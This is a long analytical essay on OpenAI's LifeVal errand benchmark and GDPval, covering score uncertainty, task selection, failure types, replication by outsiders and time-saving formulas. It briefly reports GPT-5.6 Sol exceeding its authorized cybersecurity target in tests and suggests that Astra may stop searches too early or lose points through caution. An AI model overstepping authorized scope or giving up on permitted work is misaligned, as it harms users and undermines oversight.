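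A softer standard narrows the range only a little. Suppose an attempt passes with 70 percent of the points, the mark OpenAI uses for its biology benchmark LifeSciBench. The pass rate is lowest if all the passing attempts are perfect and all the others fall just short of 70:

100 × p + 70 × (1 − p) = 80.6, so p ≈ 0.35

Astra's pass rate could therefore be as low as about 35 percent or as high as 100 percent.

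OpenAI has published scores for a few individual tasks, and the DoNews report lists three: 93.1 percent for finding a nursery, 98.0 percent for organizing flood volunteers and 90.4 percent for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. All three are well above Astra's average, so they are a poor guide to its score on a typical task.

Even a score of 93.1 percent doesn't show whether the child has a nursery place. If there were four attempts, three could have been perfect while the fourth scored 72.4 percent because it never sent the form. Or all four could have enrolled the child but missed a minor preference, which would matter far less to a parent.

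### What the maximum setting adds and costs

OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 and Astra at maximum effort. According to the data in the Korean post, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6 percent at an estimated $9.65 per attempt, and Astra scored 82.5 percent at $20.04. Astra had led by 0.6 points at the next lower setting. Raising GPT-5.6's effort by one step added 2.6 points, over four times as much as switching to Astra at the lower setting.

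OpenAI acknowledges in its chart caption that GPT-5.6 performs about as well as Astra at roughly half the cost. Across the effort settings, an attempt with Astra costs 1.9 to 2.4 times as much as one with GPT-5.6.

Astra cost more per errand than GPT-5.6 because its price per token is higher. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* puts Astra's prices at 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI usually compares it with. LifeVal's chart doesn't show which version of GPT-5.6 was tested. If it was Sol, Astra used somewhat fewer tokens per errand, which offset only part of the price difference.

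These are prices for developers, who pay by the token, while most ChatGPT users pay a subscription or nothing. They still roughly indicate what the help costs to provide. In OpenAI's survey, an activity could qualify for a task if respondents would pay roughly $8 on average for a year's help with it. A single attempt at maximum effort costs more than that with either model.

### Run-to-run noise and the choice of tasks

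The announcement gave no error ranges, as the DoNews report pointed out, but Yang and colleagues include 95 percent confidence intervals in the paper's charts. They calculated these by bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of scores at random from the existing ones.

Suppose four attempts at the nursery task scored 100, 100, 90 and 60 percent. A computer draws four scores at random from this list, allowing repeats, and might get 100, 90, 90 and 60. It takes their mean, does the same for each of the other 168 tasks, and averages the 169 means. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the interval is the range covered by the middle 95 percent of the resulting averages.

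Every repetition uses the same 169 errands, so the interval shows how much the score might change if OpenAI ran them again. It doesn't show how much the score might change with 169 different errands, which someone would need to know to judge how well Astra handles errands in general.

The intervals may cover even less than this. Yang and colleagues write that they resampled the grader's scores "for each sample", and elsewhere in the paper "sample" means a single attempt. If it means the same here, they resampled repeated grades of the same attempt, and the intervals show only how consistent the grader is.

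A rough calculation shows how much the choice of tasks could matter. Yang and colleagues don't publish the spread of scores between tasks, so assume a standard deviation of 25 points. That is plausible, since scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 80.6 can't have a standard deviation above 40. The standard error, which measures the typical error due to the choice of tasks, is then

25 ÷ √169 ≈ 1.9 points

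A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so Astra's 80.6 percent would have a range of roughly 77 to 84 percent. More attempts at each errand would not narrow that range much. If OpenAI ran each errand a hundred times, it would almost eliminate the noise between runs, but the uncertainty from having only 169 errands would remain.

If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra on two separate sets of 169 tasks, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a gap of 0.6 points would not show which model was better.

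But both models attempted the same tasks, so a more precise comparison is possible. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose GPT-5.6 earns 95, 60 and 85 percent on three tasks and Astra earns 96, 61 and 85. The scores vary widely from task to task, but the models differ by only 1, 1 and 0 points. A paired comparison uses these differences and leaves out how hard each task is.

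Suppose the two models' task scores have a correlation of 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of

25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 11.2 points

and dividing by √169 gives a standard error of about 0.9. Astra's lead could then be anything from about −1.1 to 2.3 points. For a lead of 0.6 to stand out clearly, the correlation would have to be about 0.99.

On the same assumptions, GPT-5.5's gain of 4.4 points and GPT-5.6's gain of 2.5 would both be distinguishable from chance in a paired comparison, but not in an unpaired one. GPT-5.4's gain of 23.8 points is far too large to be chance in any version of the calculation. So the evidence for progress since GPT-5.2 is strong, but there is no good evidence that Astra does errands better than GPT-5.6.

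These calculations may still understate the uncertainty because they treat the 169 tasks as independent. People who write several tasks probably bring similar preferences and chat histories to all of them. If each person wrote five tasks and the scores on them had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of Astra's average would rise from 1.9 to about 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues don't report how many people wrote the tasks.

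### Scoring 169 tasks from a plan for 702

A standard error also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger group. OpenAI planned 702 tasks in proportion to what people said they would pay for help, and it scored 169. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at those 169 or whether they kept the planned proportions.

The 169 tasks can't keep the original proportions if they still cover all 148 activities. One task for each activity would leave only 21 to reflect how much more people would pay for help with money than with a minor hobby. If OpenAI kept the proportions instead, it must have dropped many small activities, because an activity with one task in the original plan would now get only about a quarter of a task.

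The mix of tasks affects the score because every task has equal weight. Household activities account for about 29 percent of the total value in the survey, or 49 tasks out of 169. Suppose a model averages 90 percent on these and 75 percent on everything else. Its overall score would be 79.4 percent if household tasks made up 29 percent of the benchmark, but 77.3 percent if they made up 15 percent. That difference of about 2 points is more than three times the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6.

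A mismatch between the benchmark's mix of tasks and the survey's would affect the comparison between models less, since both faced the same mix. But the possibility of one makes it hard to treat 80.6 percent as a score for the $1.7 trillion worth of help that the survey describes. OpenAI hasn't published scores for each area of life, which would let readers apply the survey's weights themselves.

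### Where the models lost points

Yang and colleagues break down each model's lost points by type of failure. The total, which they call the failure rate, is the average of 1 minus the reward, so Astra's should be about 19.4 percent. Like the average reward, it is based on points, so an errand that earned 95 percent still adds a little to it.

"Incorrect information or recommendation" was the type of error that varied least across the five models. If the number of points lost to it really stayed about the same, those points have become a larger share of the points still lost. For example, 8 points would be 16 percent of GPT-5.2's losses but 41 percent of Astra's. Training a model to use browsers and computers can teach it to submit an insurance form, but won't necessarily help it choose the right plan.

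Two other types increased with Astra: required actions that it didn't complete, and reports that it couldn't find or verify information. OpenAI interprets these as side effects of better alignment, meaning that Astra keeps more closely to what the user wants and has authorized.

Some of OpenAI's other tests fit this reading. In a cybersecurity test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. A model that invents fewer facts will more often report that it couldn't find one, and on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, Astra's rate was 4.2 percent and Sol's was 12.2 percent.

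LifeVal's scoring does little to reward honesty about missing information. If a nursery's fees aren't on its website, an answer that points this out and an answer with a made-up figure may both lose the points for stating the fee. The family is much better off with the first answer, because they know they still have to ring the nursery.

One less flattering explanation is that Astra may stop too early. In a test by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent evaluation company, it averaged 24 turns per GDPval task at maximum effort, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. In each turn, a model acts and sees the result. Taking fewer turns can mean that a model is efficient, but it could also mean that the model gives up on searches that a few more attempts would have completed.

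The researchers don't describe how they sorted the failures, which might also matter. Astra could have left a payment unfinished because it waited for approval, could not find the button, or forgot about the payment, and all three could come under "required action not completed". Reading the records of these attempts would show which of these happened. OpenAI could also add a simulated user who approves reasonable requests and measure how many of the lost points Astra recovers. OSWorld 2.0 uses a simulated user to answer agents' questions.

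### GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on other tests

Astra's tiny lead on LifeVal looks odd given its results on other benchmarks. OpenAI's release page gives each model's best score at any effort setting, so the table uses LifeVal's scores at maximum effort. The comparison also assumes that the GPT-5.6 model tested in LifeVal is Sol.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
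| LifeVal | Errands for a particular person | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Long tasks on a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure information on the web | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | Answer medical questions from clinicians | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| LifeSciBench | Biology research tasks | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| MRCR, longest texts | Find the right passage in a very long conversation | 73.8% | 96.3% |
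| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work with code and data | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 99.9% |

On the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, Astra was also faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for Sol. OSWorld 2.0 is the closest of these tests to LifeVal, and even here the 6.9-point gap in scores isn't overwhelming. OpenAI used only some of the benchmark's 108 tasks, so assuming the same spread of 25 points, the gap would have a standard error of at least 3.4 points without pairing.

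Astra's largest lead, on ARC-AGI-3, depends partly on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, Astra scored 62.7 percent for $26,000. With software that also preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 percent, 37 points higher, for $19,000. OpenAI's footnote about the change mentions only Astra, so it isn't clear which software Sol used to score 7.8 percent, but Astra is far ahead either way.

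Smaller differences between models can reverse depending on who reports the scores. On DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, OpenAI reports 74.1 percent for Astra and 72.7 percent for Sol, while Artificial Analysis reports 68 percent for Astra and 72 percent for Sol.

Humanity's Last Exam can't be used to compare Astra and Sol, because OpenAI lists no score for Sol. With tools, Astra scored 57.2 percent, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 63.6. But Astra scored higher than Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, by 72.6 to 70.2, so a ranking on one test may not hold on another.

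### Why the LifeVal score barely moved

The highest possible score might be below 100 percent, because some criteria may depend on a preference the model cannot learn or on a mistake by the person who wrote them. If 15 percent of the points were unattainable, the highest possible score would be 85 percent, and Astra at maximum effort would already have earned 97 percent of the attainable points.

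A ceiling on scores would produce both the slowing gains and the nearly identical scores at maximum effort. But reviewers checked that each task was possible, and scores on one published errand reached 98 percent, so any unreachable points must be concentrated in other tasks. OpenAI could look for criteria that none of the five models has ever met and ask the people who wrote those criteria whether they still stand by them.

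Another possibility is that models miss personal details. Yang and colleagues report that models often overlook important information in old conversations, and their experiment with moving personal facts supports this. Astra is much better at finding a passage in a very long conversation, but that may not help it on LifeVal. The test of that skill gives the model the whole conversation, whereas in LifeVal the model has to find the right chat first.

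The experiment used only one model, though, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the lost points depend on personal details. If those details account for only 5 of the 19.4 points Astra lost, they can't explain much of the plateau.

LifeVal may also depend on abilities that had little room to improve. Astra's largest gains are in science, games and long texts. Choosing a health plan or comparing nurseries has more in common with finding information on the web, where Astra gained only about 1 point, and answering medical questions, where it gained about 3. Its improvement in computer use is harder to reconcile with this explanation, since LifeVal requires a lot of form-filling. But GPT-5.6 may already have been good enough at ordinary forms, and skill at a 90-minute task in unfamiliar software would add little.

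The failure types suggest that there were real changes despite the nearly level total. If Astra lost more points than GPT-5.6 to unfinished actions and reports of inability, it must have lost fewer to other failures, because the totals are almost the same. For example, Astra may have gained 4 points through greater skill and lost more than 3 through caution. This explanation has the most direct support because it rests on LifeVal's own results, but it isn't convincing without the sizes of the changes.

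GPT-5.6's possible bias when it grades its own attempts could also hide a real lead for Astra. None of these explanations excludes the others.

### GPT-6.2 and the possible ceiling

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal at about one-seventh of the cost. The comparison doesn't include an exact score or an effort setting. If it refers to the maximum setting, an attempt by GPT-6.2 Sol would cost just under $3.

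Most of the saving comes from lower prices. GPT-6.2 Sol's price per token is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's for new text, and a tenth for text the system has already processed and stored. Even with the same number of tokens, an errand would cost between a tenth and a fifth as much on GPT-6.2 Sol.

An outside test makes the claim more believable. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, or about a seventh. The index combines several tests but doesn't include LifeVal.

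GPT-6.2 Astra would be more informative to test on LifeVal than Sol, because it scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same index. If it also gained several points on LifeVal, a ceiling just above 82 percent would look unlikely. Another score near 82 would be a reason to check the rubrics before training the next model. The comparison OpenAI publicized is about Sol, so it shows that errands are getting cheaper but not whether the best score is rising.

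### GDPval scores since the launch

When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result. Graders rated its work better than or equal to the human expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached about 70.9 percent on the same measure, according to DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025). OpenAI reported 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 when it released that model in March 2026.

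The choice of tasks limits GDPval's precision too. For the 220 public tasks, the standard error of Opus 4.1's result is at most

√(0.476 × 0.524 ÷ 220) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points. It would reach that maximum only if the model always won or always lost on a given task. A range of up to 7 points either way makes the launch result too uncertain to show whether Opus 4.1 would fall short of 50 percent on a larger set of similar tasks. The rise of 23 points from there to GPT-5.2's score is much too large to come from this kind of error, assuming that OpenAI used the same tasks.

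When ties are added to the model's wins, a model that scores 50 percent has won fewer comparisons than the experts, unless there were no ties. If 20 points of GPT-5.2's 70.9 percent were ties, the model would have won 50.9 percent of comparisons outright and the experts 29.1 percent. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows the outright win rate by default, with an option to include ties, so two charts of the same comparisons can show very different numbers.

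OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra reports results on Agents' Last Exam instead of GDPval. Agents' Last Exam tests multi-step professional work, and Astra scored 59.3 percent on it, compared with 53.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 percent on GDPval and 49.3 percent on LifeVal. GDPval compares a model's work with an expert's, while LifeVal marks it against a rubric, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was better at office work than at errands.

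## What people outside the company can check

GPT-6 Astra's 80.6 percent on LifeVal and GPT-5.4's 83.0 percent on GDPval both come from OpenAI. To confirm either figure, an outsider has to run the same model on the same tasks under the same conditions and grade the results the same way. Anyone can do a rough version of this for GDPval, but nobody outside OpenAI can do it for LifeVal unless the company gives them access.

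### What it takes to repeat a score

To reproduce a LifeVal score, an outsider needs the tasks, the personal context, the simulated environments, the rubrics and the grader. The raw scores of single attempts would also help, because they show where two results differ. Suppose an outsider's average for a model came out 5 points below OpenAI's. The model might have done slightly worse on every task, or one simulated website might have failed to load and cut the scores on ten tasks from about 80 percent to zero. Both would have nearly the same effect on the average.

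| What an outsider needs | Published for LifeVal | Published for GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A few examples | Prompts for 220 of the 1,320 tasks |
| Personal context | None beyond the examples | None needed; reference files for the 220 tasks |
| Environment | A description | A list of software and an edited prompt |
| Rubrics | No usable set | None needed for the win rate |
| Grader | The model's name, its effort setting and a summary of its instructions | An automated grader that OpenAI runs as a public service |
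| Scores | Averages for each model and setting, and a few task scores | Win and tie rates for each model |

The announcement of 2 November 2026 included very little detail about method. The Korean forum post *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* appeared two days later. Its author had looked for a separate release of the tasks and found none. The DoNews report also listed the full task set, the grading code and a repeatable leaderboard as missing.

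The paper followed on 5 November and added much of the missing detail. Yang and colleagues name the grader, list the evidence it receives and explain how they weighted the activities. But they don't link to any tasks, environments, rubrics, grader prompts or raw scores, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have released them since. Even with all of these, nobody could repeat the test exactly, because the stored copy of the web changes between runs.

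The survey is the part of the work that outsiders can most nearly repeat. Yang and colleagues print the question about the perfect assistant in full and explain how they capped the answers, so another team could ask a new sample the same question. That team would have to rebuild the list of activities from the public time-use surveys and write its own comprehension checks. The new survey would test the $1.7 trillion figure but not the 80.6 percent figure.

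### Why OpenAI keeps the tasks private

LifeVal's tasks are based on conversations from real people, who could withdraw at any time. If OpenAI published the data, withdrawing would have little effect, because the company couldn't recall copies that others had downloaded.

The other reason is that AI companies train their models on text from the web, so a public task can accidentally end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI would then have to replace the task, with a new writer, new reviews and a new environment.

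Both reasons are good, but they don't cover everything OpenAI has withheld. OpenAI could publish the grader's instructions, which needn't contain anything about anyone's private life. It could also list the scores for all 169 tasks by number, without describing the tasks, and say how many tasks belong to each area of life and how many people wrote them. Readers could then calculate how much the choice of tasks affects the average. Releasing the code for the simulated websites is harder to justify, because companies could use it to train their models for the test, although it wouldn't harm the writers once OpenAI had emptied the accounts.

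### How outsiders could test LifeVal anyway

OpenAI already lets outside organizations test its models for other purposes. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. A similar evaluator could examine LifeVal on OpenAI's computers without taking any data away. It could pick 20 tasks at random, read the chats and rubrics, run Astra again and check the grades against the records of the attempts. It could also ask which tasks and websites OpenAI had used in training. The writers would have to agree to let the evaluator read their chats, and the evaluator would need the right to publish an unfavorable result.

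A public set of tasks about invented people would avoid the privacy problem. *MyPCBench* shows that researchers can build such a test. The agent works as a personal assistant on a computer with 17 simulated web applications, all filled with records for one character, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*. But no real person has used the results, so the researchers have to decide what Michael Scott would want.

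OpenAI could test how much this matters by running its five models on both real and invented histories. If the invented set showed the same large jump to GPT-5.4 and small gains after it, outsiders could use it as a reasonable substitute. If GPT-5.2 did well on the invented set, real histories probably contain some difficulty that invented ones lack.

OpenAI could also test its competitors' models, which Yang and colleagues did not do. The technical obstacles look small, because the search command they print treats the chats as ordinary files in a folder, which any agent that can run commands could search. Privacy is a harder problem, because testing Claude or Gemini would mean sending people's chats to Anthropic or Google. OpenAI could ask the writers for permission and run only the tasks of those who gave it. Even 50 tasks would show whether a competitor was 20 points ahead or behind.

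### What outsiders have built on GDPval

OpenAI was much more open about GDPval because it had no private histories to protect. Patwardhan and colleagues published the prompts and reference files for 220 tasks, after removing details that could identify the experts who wrote them. They tested four OpenAI models and three from competitors, and OpenAI's own announcement ranked a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, first.

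In December 2025, a developer who writes as amaarora pointed out that outsiders can't check the 1,100 private tasks for biases. OpenAI had also not released its harness, the software that connects a model to its files and tools, and had not tested open-weight models such as DeepSeek or Qwen. The developer wrote a replacement harness and published the code. The release that Patwardhan and colleagues describe doesn't include the experts' own deliverables, which anyone repeating the human comparisons would need.

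Epoch AI takes the results on its GDPval page from the public leaderboard and doesn't run the test itself, so finding the same win rate in both places doesn't independently confirm it.

Artificial Analysis makes new measurements with GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks but changes almost everything else.

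| | OpenAI's GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for the models | Differ between companies | The same open-source harness for every model |
| Attempts at each task | Three | One |
| Compared with | A human expert's deliverable | Another model's deliverable |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | One of three AI models for each comparison |
| Result | Win rate | Elo rating |

An Elo rating, which chess players also use, turns many pairwise results into one number for each competitor. On the usual scale,

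chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in late November 2026, with a rating of 1866. The older Claude Opus 5 had 1730. By the rating formula, a lead of 136 points means Opus 5.5 should produce the better deliverable about 69 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis allows for unreliable judges when it calculates the ratings, so the share of comparisons that Opus 5.5 actually wins may be closer to half. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856. Each of these ratings has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

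GDPval-AA can't show whether any of these models would beat a professional, because it doesn't compare them with one. It tests the models on more equal terms than OpenAI did, giving them all the same tools and limit of 250 turns. A model that depends on its own company's software may do worse here than it would for a customer using that software.

The judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, so models could favor their own work here too. Claude models hold nine of the 15 places on the page, counting different effort settings separately. But Meta and Kimi came second and third without a judge on the panel, while OpenAI has a judge and no model among the 15. Favoritism may have moved some ratings, but it can't be the main reason for that order.

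Publishing GDPval's tasks also let outsiders find faults in them. Artificial Analysis found and repaired some Microsoft Office files that the free program LibreOffice could not open because they lacked internal data. If a LifeVal file were damaged, only OpenAI could find the fault, and until it did, every model that needed the file might lose points.

### HealthBench, LifeSciBench and MentalHealthBench

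Outside experts have helped OpenAI build other tests of useful work. For HealthBench, from May 2025, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI released the conversations, the rubrics and the grading code. Its own o3 came first with 60 percent, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 with 54 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52 percent.

OpenAI could publish all this because physicians and AI models had written most of the conversations for the test. Any doctor can read a criterion about chest pain and object to it. Artificial Analysis runs all 5,000 conversations itself and grades them with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI also used. It also runs HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations, and repeats each one four times.

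LifeSciBench, the biology test on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra scored about the same, followed in June 2026. A group of 173 scientists helped OpenAI with the test's 750 tasks. OpenAI worked with more than 80 clinicians on MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026.

Experts make it more likely that a rubric rewards good science or good care. But OpenAI still chooses the experts and runs the tests, so even a long list of contributors doesn't replace a second measurement by someone outside the company. Artificial Analysis currently offers an outside score for HealthBench but not for LifeSciBench, MentalHealthBench or LifeVal, though it may just have other priorities.

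### The AI Consumer Index and Vals AI

Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and expert labor, released a consumer benchmark almost a year before LifeVal. *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) describes tasks such as finding a gift for a friend, getting a custom recipe and fixing a hole in drywall. Experts on Mercor's platform wrote the tasks, which cover shopping, food, gaming and do-it-yourself repairs.

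Mercor keeps 400 of the tasks hidden and has published another 80 with their rubrics and the software for running them. The paper, *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), covers ten models, all with web search. Part of the grading checks whether the relevant parts of an answer match the web pages the model found, so a model can lose points for inventing a price. The benchmark grades written answers, so it could test whether a model recommends a suitable nursery but not whether it enrolls the child.

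Outsiders can't repeat the main scores, because those come from the hidden tasks. They can run the same models on the 80 public ones and see whether the results look similar. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 80 tasks has a standard error of

30 ÷ √80 ≈ 3.4 points

That is precise enough to reveal a model that Mercor had placed 15 points too high, but not to rank top models whose scores are close. The launch post and the paper's abstract give different rankings in one such case. In the post, Foody and colleagues name GPT-5.1 as the best model, with 56.1 percent, while the abstract lists GPT-5 first and GPT-5.1 third. This is probably a slip or a late correction, but only Mercor can run the hidden tasks to find out.

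Mercor has a commercial interest in the results, though a different one from OpenAI's. Its *Off-the-shelf data* page offers AI companies ready-made training datasets, including tasks for consumer agents. Low scores on a Mercor benchmark suggest that models need more training on the kind of data Mercor sells. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, about a test of professional work, says that Mercor keeps the full task set private so that nobody can train on it, but licenses over 50,000 other tasks from the same network of experts. A customer could therefore raise its score on a Mercor benchmark by buying similar tasks, without seeing the hidden ones.

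Hidden tasks can still be a useful check on public ones. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page gives scores on a public test of finding information and on Mercor's extended version of it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.4 percent on the original and 67.7 percent on the extended version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6 and 73.0 percent, so it trailed by about 9 points on the original but led by about 5 on the extended version. Models may have learned from the public questions, or Mercor's additions may be harder and call for different skills. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a 9-point lead on a public test may not hold on new questions.

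Vals AI tests other companies' models, mostly on professional work in fields such as finance, software and healthcare. According to its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, Vals AI runs all of its own evaluations and creates many of the benchmarks. In its index of 6 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.1. Readers still have to trust Vals AI's choice of tasks, but it has no model of its own in the ranking.

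The index doesn't cover household errands, so it can't replace LifeVal. But it shows that two competitors' models had overtaken Astra on one outside test of useful work a month before OpenAI announced LifeVal. Readers of the LifeVal paper can't tell whether those models also do better than Astra on errands.

### Three worries about self-reported scores

People often call a score "self-reported" when the company that made the model also ran the test. The word can suggest that the figures are false, that the company chose which figures to publish, or that it designed the test to suit its product, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

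There is no evidence that OpenAI published false scores for LifeVal or GDPval, but its documents contain some apparent inconsistencies. The LifeVal announcement and paper give different numbers of survey respondents. In the GDPval announcement, OpenAI wrote that performance had more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but wrote in a chart caption that it had more than tripled. These discrepancies could come from different measures or careless editing, and neither affects a model's score.

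OpenAI also published some results that a dishonest company would have changed. It reported that a competitor had won on GDPval and that GPT-5.6 does errands about as well as Astra for half the money. Outside tests sometimes give OpenAI's models lower scores, as on the programming test DeepSWE, but a different setup could easily explain that.

Selective publication is harder to rule out, because a company that tracks ten internal tests and announces only the two with the steepest gains can still report every figure correctly. OpenAI announced LifeVal only after a year of internal use, when the scores had already risen steeply. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has other tests on which its models barely improved.

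박, who wrote the Korean post, noticed that the LifeVal charts leave out GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had announced a week later. The charts also leave out competitors' models. But OpenAI did show several effort settings for each model, with their costs, and its main comparison used the same setting for all five models rather than the best setting for Astra and a worse one for the rest.

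OpenAI left GDPval off the release page for GPT-6 Astra. It may have stopped reporting the test because it no longer led, as GDPval-AA's top 15 entries in late November included no OpenAI model. But OpenAI also had other reasons to stop, since GPT-5.4 had already matched or beaten the experts in most comparisons and expert grading is slow.

The best-supported claim is that LifeVal's design suits OpenAI's product. LifeVal draws on ChatGPT histories, requires skills that OpenAI has been training and uses an OpenAI model as its grader. Its errands also resemble those in OpenAI's advertising. OpenAI's release page for Astra shows the model searching for a pediatrician and an apartment, booking an appointment at the motor vehicle office, finding low-carb snacks and comparing kindergartens.

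OpenAI decided what counts as help, though the survey gave people outside the company a say in which activities to include. This isn't dishonest, and a company that sells an assistant should test it on what customers will ask it to do. But an assistant that talked a family out of an unnecessary purchase, or taught someone to do their own taxes, could be very useful and still lose points if the rubric required a completed order or a submitted form.

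It is less clear that LifeVal's design would favor OpenAI over its competitors. Claude scored highest on GDPval, which OpenAI also designed. LifeVal has more features than GDPval that could help OpenAI's models, but their effect could be anything from nothing to several points. Running Claude and Gemini on the same errands, with people checking a sample of the grades, would give a first estimate of that effect.

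## Whether a high score means help in practice

Even if outsiders confirmed every LifeVal score, that wouldn't show whether people were better off for handing their errands to AI. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by using a model, checking its work and redoing whatever wasn't good enough.

### Time saved after checking and redoing the work

In the simplest version, the expert tries the model once, reviews the deliverable, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

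expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the expert's review time, and H is the time the expert would need without a model. The model's win rate, w, stands in for the chance that its work is good enough.

On the 220 public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

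Using the model saves the expert 44 of 404 minutes, which makes the work 1.12 times as fast. Dividing the expert's 404 minutes by the model's 4.5 would give a speedup of 90 times, but that leaves out the time somebody spends reading the result and, three times out of five, doing the task anyway.

The model saves time only if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H, which means

w > (M + R) ÷ H = 113.5 ÷ 404 ≈ 28%

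The older o4-mini, with a win rate of 29.1 percent, would have saved the expert almost no time. GPT-4o had a win rate of only 12.5 percent and would have added an hour to the expert's work per task.

A faster model would hardly lower the break-even win rate, which would still be 27 percent if GPT-5 took no time at all. Even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still need 109 minutes to review its work.

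The expert can also ask the model again after a failure. With unlimited attempts, the expected time for GPT-5 falls to (M + R) ÷ w, or about 291 minutes, a 1.39-fold speedup. This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a task the model has failed once is probably harder for it than average. Patwardhan and colleagues expect an effect in the other direction, because experts would write better instructions and review faster after each failure.

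The result also depends on what counts as good enough. The paper defines w to include only deliverables that graders rated better than the human's, but an employer would also be happy with one that was just as good. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts GPT-5.2 at 50 percent wins and 21 percent ties. If GPT-5.2 needed as much time and review as GPT-5, it would make the expert 1.28 times as fast if only wins count, and 1.75 times as fast if ties count too.

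The review time is a rough estimate because it comes from graders who, unlike a real reviewer, had an expert's version to compare with the model's. This made errors easier to see but also gave the graders more to read. The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the prompt, and GDPval's prompts are much more detailed than most people's.

### Mistakes that cost more than the time to fix them

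The formula treats every failure alike, assuming that the expert notices it and redoes the task. A dull slide deck therefore counts as much as a dangerous medical recommendation. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Experts rated 29 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent they rated catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The researchers' examples include a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud and an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, so at most about one attempt in 55 produced a catastrophic deliverable.

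Whether catastrophic deliverables are tolerable depends on how many the reviewer catches. The formula gives an average saving of about $54 per task for GPT-5 when wages replace minutes. If reviewers missed one catastrophic deliverable in ten, one would get through about every 550 tasks. The savings over those tasks would be about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, but insulting a customer probably wouldn't.

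The formula also leaves out the terrible mistakes that human experts make. A fair calculation would count only the model's terrible mistakes beyond those experts would make, but GDPval has no severity ratings for the human work.

### The same calculation for a household

Suppose a woman needs three hours to do her tax return and values her free time at $20 an hour. An agent prepares the return instead, and she spends 20 minutes checking it. It is right 70 percent of the time. She spots the error in another 25 percent of cases and starts again herself, and in the remaining 5 percent she misses it. These figures are invented. Her expected time is

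20 + 0.25 × 180 = 65 minutes

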